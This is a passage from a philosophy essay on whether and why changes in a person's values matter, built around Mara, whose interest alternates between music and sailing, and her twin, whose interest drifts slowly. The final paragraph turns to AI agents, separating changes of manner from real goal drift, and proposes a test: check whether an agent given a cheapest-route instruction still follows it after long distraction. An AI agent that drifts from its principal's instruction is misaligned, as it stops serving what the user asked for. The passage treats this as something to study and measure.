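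A temporally neutral theory can compare the two lives as wholes. As in the case of the assistant that could end her sailing phases, Mara's average score is higher if one interest disappears for good and she takes the course that suits the other. But the average is equally high whichever interest she keeps, so on this theory she may have a reason to settle on one interest, but not on either in particular. Psychological connectedness has a similar implication, because Mara's later life would be more unified if her basic desires stopped changing, whether she ended up with music or sailing. Shemmer's argument, by contrast, supports keeping whichever interest she already has.

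Another drawback of the pill is that it makes Mara's interests permanent, even if she later learns something that ought to change them. She could end up like the pianist who keeps practising while it ruins her hands. A better pill would prevent only changes that don't come from new information or reflection. But if she took that pill on a music day, it would still put an end to her sailing, because her shifts don't come from either.

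### Sudden and gradual change

Suppose Mara has a twin whose interest also moves from music to sailing, but over ten years, in steps too small to notice. Neither new information nor reflection causes any of the steps. On the simplest desire theory, his reasons to play the piano weaken gradually while hers disappear overnight, but their reasons don't otherwise differ. On a value-based theory, neither change matters much in itself. The speed of the change doesn't show whether it was for the better.

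The cause of a change in values matters more than its speed. Someone may abandon a political cause in a single afternoon because she has understood what its leaders did, and this abrupt change responds to reasons. Someone else may become more conformist over twenty years in the police without ever considering whether he should, so his change may not respond to reasons even though it is gradual. Erratic change therefore differs in kind from change that comes from reflection, but not from every gradual change.

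The speed of the change still has practical consequences. The twin has time to finish his courses, sell the piano at a good price and get used to what is happening. He also has strong psychological connections to who he was the day before, even if he has as little in common with who he was ten years earlier as Mara has with who she was last week.

But gradual drift is also easier to overlook. Suppose the twin's interest in music falls by 2 per cent a month, and that he could stop the decline at any time with a pill whose side effects would be as bad for him as losing 5 per cent of that interest. If he looks only one month ahead, he will never take it, because each month he stands to lose only 2 per cent. After three years, he will have less than half his original interest. If he had looked three years ahead at the start, he would have taken the pill then. Mara isn't likely to make this mistake,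 since she stands to lose her whole interest in music at the next shift.

Observers can also mistake a change of manner for a change of values, particularly in AI agents built on language models. Such an agent might begin a long conversation formally and end it casually, or play a pirate because a user asked for a story. Neither change shows that the agent has a new goal. To measure drift in its goals, an experimenter could adapt the test for whether Mara's desires have changed. The experimenter could ask the agent to find the cheapest way to make a series of journeys, expose it to distractions over a long period, and check whether it still chooses the cheapest route when a faster one is available. If it doesn't, she could remind it of the original instruction. An agent that then goes back to choosing cheap routes may only have lost track of the instruction. If it remembers the instruction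 and still chooses faster routes in several settings, that is better evidence that its goal has changed.
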